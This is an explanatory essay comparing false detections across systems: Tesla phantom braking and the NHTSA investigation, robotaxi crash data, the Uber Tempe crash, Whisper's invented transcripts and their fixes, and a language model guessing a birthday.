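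In the tracker, as in a language model, an early mistake makes its continuation more likely. Once a model has written "Haruki" in an answer about the Nobel Prize, "Murakami" is almost certain to follow. But the car receives a new scan many times a second, and a change in the evidence can remove the mistake, as it did when the false car shrank. A language model that answers from memory gets no new evidence about the laureate while it writes. The two systems may therefore reinforce errors in the same way but differ greatly in how they can recover from them.

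### The investigation of 695,000 Teslas

The largest public record of phantom braking comes from an investigation by NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, into 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars. The opening notice, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (February 2022), reports 354 complaints over nine months and estimates that the problem could affect 416,000 cars. Drivers reported that the cars braked at highway speed without warning, often several times in one trip.

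On 29 June 2026, the agency closed the investigation, PE22002, which by then covered 695,000 cars. The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), lists 1,182 complaints to the agency and 25,731 reports from Tesla, a total of 25,900 without duplicates. It also lists 3,547 unique vehicle identification numbers but does not show which reports they came from. If they cover all the reports, about half a percent of the cars account for every reported incident, with an average of seven per car.

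Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Losing 10 mph in three seconds is ordinary slowing, at about 1.5 metres per second squared, but losing 20 mph in one second takes nearly 9, close to the limit of a car's brakes on a dry road. The drivers saw no vehicle ahead in their lane that could explain the braking. They typically pressed the accelerator to override it, and the cars neither stopped completely nor steered out of their lane. NHTSA identified no crashes.

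Many drivers reported that the braking happened on fast roads in sunny weather, with shadows on the road surface. This suggests that the cameras' software sometimes mistook a shadow for an obstacle. But sun and shadows are common on highways, and NHTSA does not report how often the same cars drove over shadows without braking.

NHTSA also found that some of the behaviour in Tesla's complaint and field data "aligned with" the company's switch in mid-2021 from combining radar with cameras to using cameras alone. Removing radar could plausibly have made cars brake for shadows, because a shadow reflects no radio waves and radar could therefore have contradicted the cameras. But a car without radar also has to judge the distance and speed of real vehicles from images, so the timing would fit a misjudged truck in the next lane equally well.

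The name "phantom braking" also covered faults in more than one system. NHTSA's investigation concerned cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance software. It excluded automatic emergency braking, which is a separate safety function. The Washington Post reported that Tesla had already recalled a version of Full Self-Driving in October 2021 because of false positives in emergency braking. A driver's complaint that the car had braked for nothing might therefore have involved either the driver-assistance features or emergency braking.

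Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 that targeted the unexpected braking. Reports later fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 up to the close of the investigation. The updates probably helped, but complaints are a poor measure of how often cars brake unexpectedly. NHTSA noticed that complaints clustered around public events such as a recall, the opening of its own investigation and press coverage. Owners may also stop complaining once they get used to the braking or sell the car. The yearly figures begin almost two years after the updates, so they can't show whether reports dropped suddenly when the new software arrived.

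NHTSA closed the investigation because it saw "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers", but added that the closure was not a finding that no safety defect exists. Its reasons concern the harm the braking did rather than its cause, and the agency does not identify any object the software wrongly reported in the closing document. After four years and nearly 26,000 reports, false detection remains a reasonable explanation that nobody has publicly confirmed.

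### Did half of driverless-car crashes begin with a false object?

In *Identifying research gaps through self-driving car data analysis* (2024), Cummings and Bauchwitz studied California crashes involving driverless taxis from Cruise, Waymo and Zoox. Land Line, a US trucking magazine, reported in *Self-driving vehicles not ready for prime time, study suggests* (2025) that only 10 percent of the crashes resulted from a failure to detect an object, while about half involved a car detecting objects that did not exist.

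That would make false detection the main cause of crashes in these cars. The study combined several sets of records, including crash reports to NHTSA and to California's motor vehicle department, and sorted the crashes by primary cause. In the largest category, another vehicle ran into the back of the driverless car. In *Missy Cummings*, a Center for Auto Safety podcast interview about the study, the speakers take these crashes as a sign that the cars were stopping for things that weren't there.

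Investigators can attribute a rear-end crash to a false object only if the driverless car braked without good reason and did so because its software reported something that did not exist. A crash report may support the first condition if it describes a sudden stop on an empty road. To establish the second, investigators need the list of objects the software had in memory at that moment, or something equivalent.

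The press account appears to have skipped these steps. Land Line counted more than 200 crashes over two years, and in nearly half of them another vehicle hit the driverless car from behind. That is almost the same share as the "about half" that supposedly involved nonexistent objects. Both figures could be right only if nearly every rear-end crash began with a false detection.

Cummings later gave a much lower figure. In her 2025 paper on weapons, she attributed about 10 percent of crashes in the federal data to missed detections and wrote that false positives had caused "twice as many", though "the exact number is unknown". That would put false positives at about 20 percent of crashes instead of half. She does not explain there how she separated these crashes from other rear-end collisions, so the lower figure also needs caution.

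On 11 March 2025, Land Line cited Zoox as an example because NHTSA was investigating the company for what the magazine called "this exact issue". Two days later, Zoox gave a different explanation in a recall filing.

According to *ADS Software May Cause Unexpected Hard Braking* (2025), NHTSA's acknowledgement of that recall, Zoox's cars could brake hard when a motorcyclist rapidly approached from behind or a cyclist entered a nearby crosswalk. The recall covered 258 vehicles, all of which already had corrected software by November 2024. NHTSA concluded in *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025), which closed its investigation, that the cars had contributed to four collisions, three of them with injuries. Each collision involved a vulnerable road user, such as a cyclist or motorcyclist. Zoox stated that its software might have "incorrectly anticipated a collision".

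The cyclists and motorcyclists were real, and the error lay in predicting what would happen next or in deciding how hard to brake. It would still have looked like phantom braking to someone in a car behind. The fix would differ from the fix for braking at a shadow, because training the detector on more pictures of empty roads would not help a car that correctly detects a motorcyclist but wrongly predicts a collision.

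Newer crash data also show that the direction of impact is weak evidence about what the software detected. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviewed 78 serious crashes that Waymo reported between mid-August 2025 and mid-March 2026. In 48 of them, or 62 percent, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, a larger share than in the older study. But in 24 of the 48 the Waymo was standing at a stop sign or a red light, and only 13 were rear-end crashes into a moving Waymo. Counting every rear-end crash as a false detection would have been wrong for at least half of them. These crashes involved later software and a single company, so they don't disprove the lower estimate for 2021 to 2023.

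Most crashes in these records are also small. In *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimated that only 22 percent of 736 crashes with automation engaged were serious enough that someone would likely have reported them to the police. Probably no one reconstructs the software's decisions after a scraped bumper the way the NTSB did in Tempe.

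None of this makes driverless taxis especially dangerous. GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, cites the institute's main finding that Waymo's cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) warns, however, that companies report their data too inconsistently to allow a common standard. A car with a good overall record can still sometimes brake for shadows, because a total crash rate doesn't separate crashes by cause.

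### The pedestrian in Tempe

The Tempe crash was the reverse of phantom braking. A person was on the road, and the sensors detected her almost six seconds before impact, but the car hardly slowed down. This was partly because engineers had added a feature to stop the car from braking unnecessarily.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's car approached at about 44 mph. The NTSB reconstructed what its software recorded:

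| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, and not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and the lane to the left |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the left |
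| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, explains that the software's design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Whenever her label changed, the prediction stage discarded her earlier positions. The software then treated her as a new object with no known movement and predicted that she would stay where she was. If the label lasted long enough, it assumed that she was travelling along the next lane, as a vehicle or a bicycle normally would. The wrong labels might have been harmless if the software had kept her earlier positions, because a line through them would have led into the car's path.

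One candidate for a mechanism that cars and chatbots share was a learned expectation overriding good evidence. The Tempe crash involved a similar error, but the expectation came from rules that engineers wrote by hand. The software predicted typical behaviour instead of the actual movement of the woman in front of it. By design, it discarded her earlier positions and assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks. Hand-written expectations also produced this kind of error in FRUMP, an early program for reading news stories.

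The software did not predict a collision until 1.2 seconds before impact. It then held off braking for one second, which Uber called action suppression, so that it could check the hazard or the human operator could take over. Uber told the NTSB that it had added this delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason. The software did not warn the operator when the delay began. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

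The changing labels probably did more harm than the pause. They had already taken up more than four seconds, in which ordinary braking would have been enough. Even after the pause, the software would use its full permitted braking only if this could prevent the collision altogether, which was already impossible with 1.2 seconds left. Without the pause, the same rules would have triggered an audible warning a second earlier and started a gentle slowdown. Volvo's own emergency braking might have been another safeguard, but it was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies.

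Engineers would accept such a pause because its benefit appears sooner than its harm. Suppose, using invented figures, that a test fleet's software reports 100 emergencies and 98 are false. A one-second wait that clears 90 of the false ones makes the ride much smoother, and the improvement shows up in the data immediately. In each of the two real emergencies, a car at 43 mph travels another 19 metres before it responds, but months may pass before one occurs. Uber's engineers also had reason to worry about sudden stops. The company's test cars had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. The NTSB does not report how many of those 25 followed unnecessary braking.

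Raising a threshold can drop a real object from the list. Requiring more frames or adding a pause keeps the object on the list but delays the response, and at high speed a late response can be as bad as none. In Tempe, the detector had the woman on its list for most of the approach, but the later stages of the system did not trigger braking in time.

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) measured the effect of such delays in simulation. When the software dropped the vehicle ahead from its list of objects for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, 27.3 percent of runs ended in a collision. The crashes happened after the vehicle reappeared, because the software treated it as a new object and began to brake an average of 0.6 seconds later than normal. This resembles the Tempe fault, in which the software also lost a known object's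 history. Stop-and-go traffic had fewer collisions, but the gap to the vehicle ahead shrank below one metre in 34.6 percent of runs, compared with 2.3 percent normally. Of the perception errors in the experiment, missed objects reduced safety the most.

Braking for a false alarm mainly endangers people in the vehicles behind, so *MirrorGuard* adds a following car to some of its simulations, with a driver who takes 1.75 seconds to react to the unexpected braking. At 65 mph, that car would travel about 50 metres before its driver reacted. The danger of a needless stop therefore depends on the traffic, so a braking rule that suits an empty test route may be wrong for a busy highway.

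Better software can sometimes reduce both false alarms and misses. After the crash, Uber removed the pause, allowed hard braking even when it could only soften an impact, and kept each object's earlier positions when its label changed. The company then ran the sensor data from Tempe through the new software and reported that the car would have identified the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This was Uber's own simulation, and the software included other changes, so the result doesn't show which change made the difference. Uber also told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed the pause. At the time, it was testing on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph, which is less demanding than the speed of over 40 mph at which the earlier software had failed.

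## A speech recogniser writes words nobody said

The correct transcript of a recording in which nobody speaks is blank, just as the correct list of obstacles on an empty road is empty. A speech recogniser that writes a sentence anyway has produced something like a false detection. But the standard measure of a recogniser's accuracy can't be calculated for such a recording.

That measure, the word error rate, compares the recogniser's transcript with the reference transcript. It counts substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words):

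word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ number of words in the reference

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser. A speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper wrote "Take the bread and add butter", followed by "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." The transcript has two substitutions, "take" for "pick" and "add" for "peanut", and the second sentence adds nine insertions. Eleven errors divided by six reference words give a word error rate of 183 percent.

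The formula divides by zero when the speaker says nothing, so for recordings without speech, *Calm-Whisper* (Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues, 2025) instead measures the share of clips for which the recogniser writes anything.

When a recording contains both speech and pauses, words invented during the pauses count as insertions but barely change the word error rate. An interview of 2,000 words with 80 errors has a word error rate of 4 percent. Adding the nine words about softened butter raises it to 4.45 percent, and correcting nine small slips elsewhere would bring it back to 4 percent. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (Frieske and Shi, 2024) found that the word error rate can't be used to distinguish models that invent text from models that don't.

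Test recordings can hide the problem too, because their makers usually cut them to the parts with speech. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, ran a large version of Whisper on 8,000 clips from each of several collections and counted long repetitions and words written where a separate detector found no voice. Whisper failed in one of these ways on 0.41 percent of clips from GigaSpeech, a set of podcasts and YouTube videos cut to the speech. It failed on 54.7 percent of clips from AudioSet, which also come from YouTube but are not cut to the speech.

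### How Whisper produces a transcript

OpenAI released Whisper in 2022, after training it on 680,000 hours of internet audio and the accompanying text. The program processes sound in 30-second windows and pads shorter clips to that length. A network called the encoder turns each window into a sequence of features, which describe the sound at successive moments. A second network, the decoder, then writes the text one word piece at a time.

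The decoder works like a language model, except that it chooses each word piece using the encoder's features as well as the word pieces it has already written. It stops when it picks the end-of-transcript marker.

Clear speech produces features that strongly favour particular words, but when the window is empty the features favour no word strongly, and the decoder's learned expectations have more influence. Suppose that the end marker gets a probability of 0.30 and "Thank" gets 0.35 (invented figures). If the program picks "Thank", it may then give "you" a probability of 0.95 and continue the sentence. A chatbot that starts to name the wrong Nobel laureate goes wrong in the same way, but Whisper has a recording that could have corrected it.

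Whisper can abstain from transcribing a window of audio, because its decoder also estimates the probability that the window contains no speech. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) explains that by default the program discards its text only if this probability exceeds 0.6 and the average logarithm of the word pieces' probabilities falls below −1, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 0.37 per piece. If the no-speech probability is 0.9 but the pieces typically score 0.5, the program keeps the text. The rule in effect treats fluent text as evidence of speech, so it can keep stock phrases, which are very fluent, even when nobody spoke.

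*From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) describes how Whisper tries again if its first attempt scores badly, this time picking word pieces partly at random. The same recording can therefore produce different invented text. When Koenecke and colleagues ran the bread-and-butter recording again a few weeks later, the mixing bowl was gone and the extra sentence was about dipping sticks in egg wash. Because they had left the randomness setting at zero, they suspected that Whisper relied too heavily on OpenAI's language-model technology. The retries seem a simpler explanation of why the text varied, though not of why there was any extra text.

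### Recognisers that work frame by frame

Other recognisers tie their output more closely to particular moments in the recording. One design, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), divides the sound into short frames and assigns each a letter, a word piece or a "blank". The program then merges adjacent repeats and removes the blanks, so c, c, blank, a, t, t becomes "cat". *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (Sayed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied models with 40-millisecond frames, for which a silent four-second clip should produce 100 blanks and an empty transcript.

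A CTC recogniser inserts a word only if it scores a letter or word piece above the blank in some frame. An object detector makes a similar error when its score for a shadow passes the threshold. The recogniser's choice for one frame doesn't depend on the text chosen for earlier frames, so a mistaken "thank" doesn't make "you" more likely.

A transducer lies between CTC and Whisper. *Exploration of End-to-End ASR for OpenSTT* (2020) describes its two extra parts, a predictor that processes the text so far and a joiner that combines the predictor's output with the encoder's features. A transducer therefore learns which words are likely to come next, but it still processes the recording frame by frame, and at every frame it can output a blank and go to the next frame.

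*Exploring Neural Transducers for End-to-End Speech Recognition* (2017) compared all three designs on a corpus of about 10,000 hours. On a silent example, the CTC model and the transducer wrote nothing, but the model with a Whisper-style decoder produced output. On noisy recordings, that model behaved much like a language model, writing arbitrary text while repeatedly returning to the same moment of sound.

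In a larger comparison, Wang and colleagues ran 8,732 clips of city noise, each up to four seconds long, through Whisper large-v3 and a CTC recogniser. Whisper produced text for 99.97 percent of the clips and the CTC model for 13.52 percent. Most of Whisper's transcripts were trivial ("so" accounted for 55.2 percent of the clips), but 742 were longer than five word pieces.

The gap is large, but the design may not be its only cause. Whisper's training text came from the internet, while the CTC model's came mostly from established speech collections with more careful transcripts. The 2017 comparison avoids much of this problem, but its only evidence about silence is a single example.

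The designs also seem to differ in the kind of text they insert. Sayed and colleagues ran a CTC model and a transducer on 10,058 recordings, many of them distorted or accented. They flagged transcripts that diverged sharply from the reference, nearly all because they shared no run of four words with it, and used a language model to identify which were fluent inventions. These made up one of the 185 flagged CTC transcripts and eight of the 116 from the transducer. They roughly estimate that the flag missed about 28 more from the transducer, which would bring its total to fewer than four per 1,000 recordings. In one of the eight, a remark about birds that look like a dinosaur became a remark about things that "look like a diamond sword", an invention that still partly follows the sound.

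Sayed and colleagues then disabled parts of the two models, including the last stage of each encoder. The language model judged 354 of the resulting transcripts and found no fluent inventions. Without its last encoder stage, the CTC model mostly wrote garbled fragments that partly resembled the speech, and the transducer mostly repeated itself. When these recognisers can't use information from the sound, they usually write nonsense that a reader would notice. The researchers didn't do the same to Whisper, so the contrast with its fluent sentences is suggestive but indirect.

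### A misheard word and an invented sentence

The word error rate counts misheard and invented words the same way. A recogniser that writes "this guy" for "the sky" has misheard similar sounds. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to distinguish mishearing from text with no basis in the sound. A reader can often repair a mishearing, such as "orchestra violence" for "orchestra violins", an example Koenecke and colleagues mention, but nothing in the invented text about softened butter would lead a reader back to what the speaker said.

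For *HALAS* (Barański, Jasiński and colleagues, 2026), members of the same Polish group later asked ten paid annotators to make this distinction by ear. The annotators listened to 3,611 clips from company earnings calls and marked any words in seven recognisers' transcripts that had no phonetic counterpart in the audio. Two people marked each clip independently and agreed well, and a third settled their differences.

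Whisper large-v3 invented words in 23.8 percent of the clips, the older large-v2 in 43.8 percent, and Nvidia's Parakeet-TDT, the transducer in the group, in 33.7 percent. The researchers deliberately picked clips on which the recognisers disagreed most, so these aren't everyday rates, but they show that transducers also insert words on real speech. Parakeet's ten most common phrases made up 83 percent of its inventions, compared with 59 percent for large-v3, and most were minor. However, a language model rated more than a quarter of Parakeet's inventions as severe distortions of the meaning.

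These results look less favourable to transducers than those of Sayed and colleagues, partly because even a single extra "okay" counts here, while Sayed and colleagues counted only fluent departures from the topic. Thirteen phrases appear on the lists of all seven recognisers, among them "thank you", "question" and "ahead". The last two sound like an earnings call, where the host repeatedly tells people to go ahead with their question. The recognisers may have filled unclear moments with what people usually say at such points.

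The distinction is hard to draw when the invention is very short. Jasiński and colleagues tested three kinds of automatic detector on the Whisper large-v3 transcripts from this collection. All three missed 12 percent of the inventions, nearly all of them single words such as "was" or "the". An extra "the" might come from a breath that sounded like a word or from the decoder's tendency to write grammatical sentences, and it is impossible to tell which from the transcript alone.

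### Inventions during pauses and in recordings without speech

The best-known figures on Whisper come from interviews with people who have aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, and with a control group. Koenecke and colleagues cut nearly 40 hours of the interviews into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper twice, in April and May 2023. They looked for segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and Whisper had written more than the speaker said, then checked them by hand. This method misses any invented text that was the same in both transcripts.

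The researchers found invented text in 187 segments, or 1.4 percent. Of the 312 transcripts with invented text, 38 percent contained something they classed as harmful, such as violence, a made-up relationship or a false claim to authority. After one speaker said that Cinderella danced with the prince, Whisper added "Thank you for watching!" Another speaker described a boy picking up an umbrella, and Whisper added that he killed a number of people.

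Whisper's transcripts contained invented text in 1.7 percent of segments from people with aphasia and 1.2 percent of those from the control group. Pauses are a plausible reason for the difference, since on average 41 percent of a segment from a speaker with aphasia contained no voice, compared with 15 percent for the controls. Within the aphasia group, though, the share without voice was only slightly higher in segments with invented text (42.4 percent) than in the rest (40.6 percent), so pauses are a weak predictor of which recordings will fail.

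Recognisers from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, AssemblyAI and Rev AI produced nothing comparable on the 187 segments, and Koenecke and colleagues concluded that the problem was specific to OpenAI at the time. The comparison is unfair to Whisper, because they had chosen segments on which Whisper had already failed. Another recogniser that invented text just as often, but on other segments, would have appeared to have no such problem. When they ran Whisper on the 187 segments again in December 2023, it invented text in only 12, which they attribute to updates.

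The rates are much higher when the audio contains no speech. In their 2025 study, Barański and colleagues collected 301,317 sound files without speech or music, including traffic, animals, artificial noise and silence. Whisper large-v3 wrote words or numbers for 40.3 percent of them. "Thank you" accounted for a quarter of these outputs and "thanks for watching" for another tenth. Others included longer messages thanking viewers and credits for a community of volunteer subtitlers.

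The 1.4 percent and the 40.3 percent don't conflict, since one is a share of spoken segments and the other is a share of files in which every word is wrong. Rates for the same model on the same sounds also differ, because researchers count different things. For the city noise clips, Wang and colleagues count any output and report 99.97 percent. Aparin and colleagues count every clip that passes Whisper's two-part filter and report 95.98 percent. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala, 2026) reports 76.08 percent after discarding text whenever the no-speech probability is above 0.6.

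### Subtitles, decoder or encoder

The wording most likely comes from subtitles. Many online videos end with a caption thanking viewers while only music plays. Aparin and colleagues argue that Whisper learned from such pairings of audio and captions to associate non-speech sounds with fluent text. If so, Whisper would be using a shortcut, like the image classifier that relied on grass to recognise cows.

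A shortcut of that kind should link particular sounds to particular words, and to a small extent it does. Whisper has transcribed a barking dog as "dog, dog, dog, dog". But when Barański and colleagues cut or extended 200 sound files to different lengths, at most 31 percent of the invented texts matched what Whisper had written for the original file. The length of the clip mattered more. Whisper wrote something for 52.1 percent of the one-second versions, 11.6 percent of the ten-second ones and 62.3 percent of those lasting 30 seconds. The subtitles therefore do much more to explain which words Whisper writes than when it writes them. The 2017 model, which had a similar decoder but was trained on other data, also produced output on silence.

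That points to the decoder, and tests of a setting called beam size offer some evidence. With a beam size of one, the decoder extends a single version of the text. With five, it keeps five candidates and looks for the most probable text overall. Barański and colleagues compared these settings on recordings of speech with added stretches of noise. The wider search produced more text that was probable as language but did not match the audio. Raising the beam size from one to five increased the share of transcripts with detectable inventions from 19.5 to 28.2 percent, and the share of those inventions that contained a known stock phrase from about 25 to 52 percent.

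Wang and colleagues studied one type of attention head in Whisper's decoder, a small unit that determines how much each earlier word piece influences the next. Each decoder layer has 20 of these heads. They switched off one head number at a time, in every layer at once, and measured the effect on the city noise clips. With heads 1, 6 and 11 switched off, Whisper wrote something for 24.1 percent of the clips instead of 99.97 percent, but its word error rate on clean audiobook recordings rose from 2.12 to 3.57 percent.

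They then switched the heads back on and retrained only those three on 105 hours of noise with blank transcripts. The rate on city noise fell to 15.51 percent, and the word error rate was 2.19 percent, hardly worse than before. Their summary that three of 20 heads cause most of the problem makes it sound more localised than it is. The decoder has 32 layers, so the three head numbers refer to 96 heads out of 640, and there is no obvious reason for head 1 in one layer to do the same job as head 1 in another.

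Aparin and colleagues intervened earlier, in the encoder. They used a sparse autoencoder, an additional network that re-expresses the encoder's internal numbers as thousands of features, only 50 of which are active at any moment. A simple classifier identified the features that best separated the noise clips that pass Whisper's filter from those that don't. During transcription, they used a technique called steering to push 25 of these features in the small version of Whisper, and ten in large-v3, towards the values typical of rejected clips.

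On a test set of 26,963 clips, most of them without speech, steering cut the hallucination rate from 72.63 to 14.11 percent in the small version and from 86.88 to 27.33 percent in large-v3. Aparin and colleagues infer that the fault already appears in the encoder's representation of the sound, not only in the decoder.

The inference is weaker than it appears from the numbers. The decoder gets all its information about the recording from the encoder, so changing the encoder's features will change the text even if the fault is in the decoder. Also, the rate measures how often Whisper's filter would reject a clip, and the experimenters shifted the features towards those of rejected clips.

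Damaging the model can also lower the rate of false output, so a lower rate helps locate the fault only if the model can still transcribe speech. When Aparin and colleagues steered the first encoder layer of the small version of Whisper, the rate fell to 0.89 percent, but the word error rate on clean speech rose to about 124 percent. When Wang and colleagues retrained the whole decoder on noise, Whisper wrote almost nothing for the city sounds, but its word error rate on speech reached 100 percent.

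By that standard, the retrained attention heads are better evidence than the steered encoder. Steering large-v3 raised the word error rate on clean English speech from 2.11 to 3.70 percent and the character error rate on one set of Chinese recordings from 10.5 to 66.2 percent. Part of the damage to Chinese came from the sparse autoencoder itself, probably because its training data contained no Chinese. Wang and colleagues tested speech only in English, so their retraining may have done similar undetected damage in other languages.

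Zolkepli's results make it doubtful that a few attention heads are the source of the problem, although his training data and test sounds differ from those of Wang and colleagues. He retrained large-v3 in many configurations. Some changed only the attention parts, and others also changed the feed-forward parts, the layers that process each position separately. In all 15 matched comparisons on his main training mixture, the model wrote words for real recordings without speech less often when he retrained the feed-forward parts too. When he retrained only the attention parts, it still wrote words for at least 76 percent of these recordings.

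The most plausible explanation is that the decoder learned stock phrases from subtitles and other web text, but had few training examples in which the correct output was no text. When an audio window contains no speech, the encoder features have too little influence to prevent the decoder from producing those phrases. The Cruise robotaxi that hit a bus failed similarly, when a learned expectation overrode correct laser measurements.

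### Remedies that also delete speech

The simplest remedy, which doesn't require changing Whisper, is to use a separate program called a voice activity detector to find the speech in a recording and remove the rest before transcription. Barański and colleagues added noise before or after short recordings of speech, which raised Whisper's word error rate to 104.8 percent. Cutting out the noise with a good voice activity detector reduced the rate to 8.0 percent. Removing repetitions and known stock phrases from the finished transcript instead reduced it to 17.1 percent, and using both methods reduced it to 6.5 percent.

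Neither voice activity detection nor phrase filtering removes all invented text. Wang and colleagues note that the popular voice activity detector Silero correctly classified only 61 percent of clips in a collection of environmental sounds. A phrase filter can't safely remove "thank you", the most common invented phrase, because people often say it. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala built a filter from other sounds, but on the city noise clips it lowered the rate of invented text only from 76.08 to 75.41 percent.

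They propose a change to the decoder instead. They compared its internal numbers on noise clips that had produced text with those on clips that hadn't, found the few directions in which the two groups differed most, and removed those components during transcription. Averaged over three sizes of Whisper and three sets of sounds, this cut the rate from 31.31 to 2.44 percent, but it also made large-v3 discard 10.5 percent of clean speech recordings. When they applied the change only to clips that Whisper already gave at least a small probability of containing no speech, the average rate was 3.74 percent, and large-v3 discarded 2.86 percent of the clean recordings.

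Zolkepli found that retrained models can show the same trade-off that a threshold imposes on an object detector. He tested a Malay version of Whisper whose makers had added noise with blank transcripts to its training data. It had become less likely to write anything, whether or not someone was speaking. It wrote words for 9.3 percent of sounds without speech, compared with 89.9 percent for large-v3. But when a computer voice said one of the stock phrases, it recovered the phrase 41.1 percent of the time, compared with 69.8 percent.

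To fix this, he trained on both kinds of example. He collected 40,891 phrases that recognisers tend to invent, generated speech for the more frequent ones, and combined these recordings in training with noise that had blank transcripts. He compared 33 pairs of models that differed only in whether their training included the spoken phrases. The model trained with them wrote less on real recordings without speech in 31 pairs and recovered more spoken phrases in 32. His best model wrote words on 2.4 percent of silent clips instead of 61.9 percent, and recovered 82.7 percent of the phrases.

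Unlike a change of threshold, this reduced both errors, which suggests that the model had learned something about the difference between speech and noise. But it still wrote words for 47.8 percent of the real recordings without speech, and its average error across 58 languages rose from 0.305 to 0.398 wrong characters per reference character.

### Newer recognisers and medical notes

Newer recognisers also write text when a recording contains only noise. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, not OpenAI's Whisper, tested several on such recordings. Qwen3-ASR and Seed-ASR each wrote text for 25.2 percent of the files and FunASR for 29.3 percent. The study's own system, which learns to estimate how uncertain the sound is, did so for 4.5 percent. The researchers chose the noise files themselves, so these rates can't be ranked against Whisper's.

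Some newer models may have inherited the problem. Developers often train a recogniser on transcripts that Whisper has written, after filtering out the obvious inventions. Zolkepli argues that the filter removes the recordings from which the new model could have learned to write nothing, but he didn't test any of these models. Wang and colleagues report that the makers of one such model, Distil-Whisper, found it less prone to invent text than Whisper on long recordings.

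An invented sentence could do the most harm in medicine. Fortune (2024) carried an Associated Press report on Whisper's use in hospitals. More than a dozen engineers, developers and researchers told the agency that the program makes up passages or whole sentences. Koenecke and colleagues found invented health conditions in Whisper's transcripts of their interviews. After a man said that his wife had made him a doctor's appointment, Whisper added a remark about somebody having "quite a handicap". They warn that Whisper could similarly add drugs that nobody prescribed to a patient's notes.

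The 1.4 percent rate from those interviews may not hold in a clinic, where the microphones, the software around Whisper and the conversations all differ. But hospitals treat stroke patients with aphasia, who speak with the long pauses that seem to make Whisper more likely to invent text.

The remedies also carry a medical risk. The more cautious decoder change dropped 2.86 percent of spoken segments in clean audiobook recordings. At that rate, a consultation of 200 segments would lose about six, and one of them might be the patient's only mention of an allergy. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala suggest marking doubtful passages for a person to check instead of deleting them, which requires the clinic to keep the recording.

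## A language model invents a fact

A language model asked for a stranger's birthday has only the question to work from, whereas a speech recogniser has a recording. For *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to give the day and month only if it knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai was born in the autumn.

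### From the question to a date

The model splits the question into word pieces and represents each piece as a list of numbers, which its layers update in turn. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) traced how Gemma 2, a family of small models from Google, processes names. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last word piece. Later heads extract the relevant fact from that piece and copy it to the end of the prompt, where the model scores the possible next pieces.

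This route should produce 14 March for Einstein, because the training text repeats that date many times. The later heads probably have little to extract for Kalai, but the model still has to produce a next piece. The question specifies a date format, and in the training text a date usually follows such a question. These learned patterns are enough to produce a plausible birthday.

A language model can be very unsure and still answer most of the time. Suppose it gives 20 percent of its probability to "I don't know" and spreads the other 80 percent evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets about 0.2 percent, roughly a ninetieth of the probability of "I don't know". But if the software picks at random in proportion to these probabilities, it writes a date four times out of five, because the small probabilities add up. An object detector whose candidates all scored this low would report nothing,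 because each candidate has to pass the threshold on its own.

This also differs from the image classifier, which gives a misleadingly high score when it labels a deer a car. In the birthday example, the model correctly gives every date a low score, but the reader sees only "15-06". The three different answers fit this explanation, since a model that had stored one wrong date would tend to repeat it.

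### Missing facts, unretrieved facts and miscounted letters

The model probably never learned Kalai's birthday. Birthdays follow no pattern, so learning a thousand of them doesn't help with the next one, and for each person there are 364 wrong dates. The model can learn a birthday only from text that contains it, and for most people such text is rare or doesn't exist. Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on errors of this kind.

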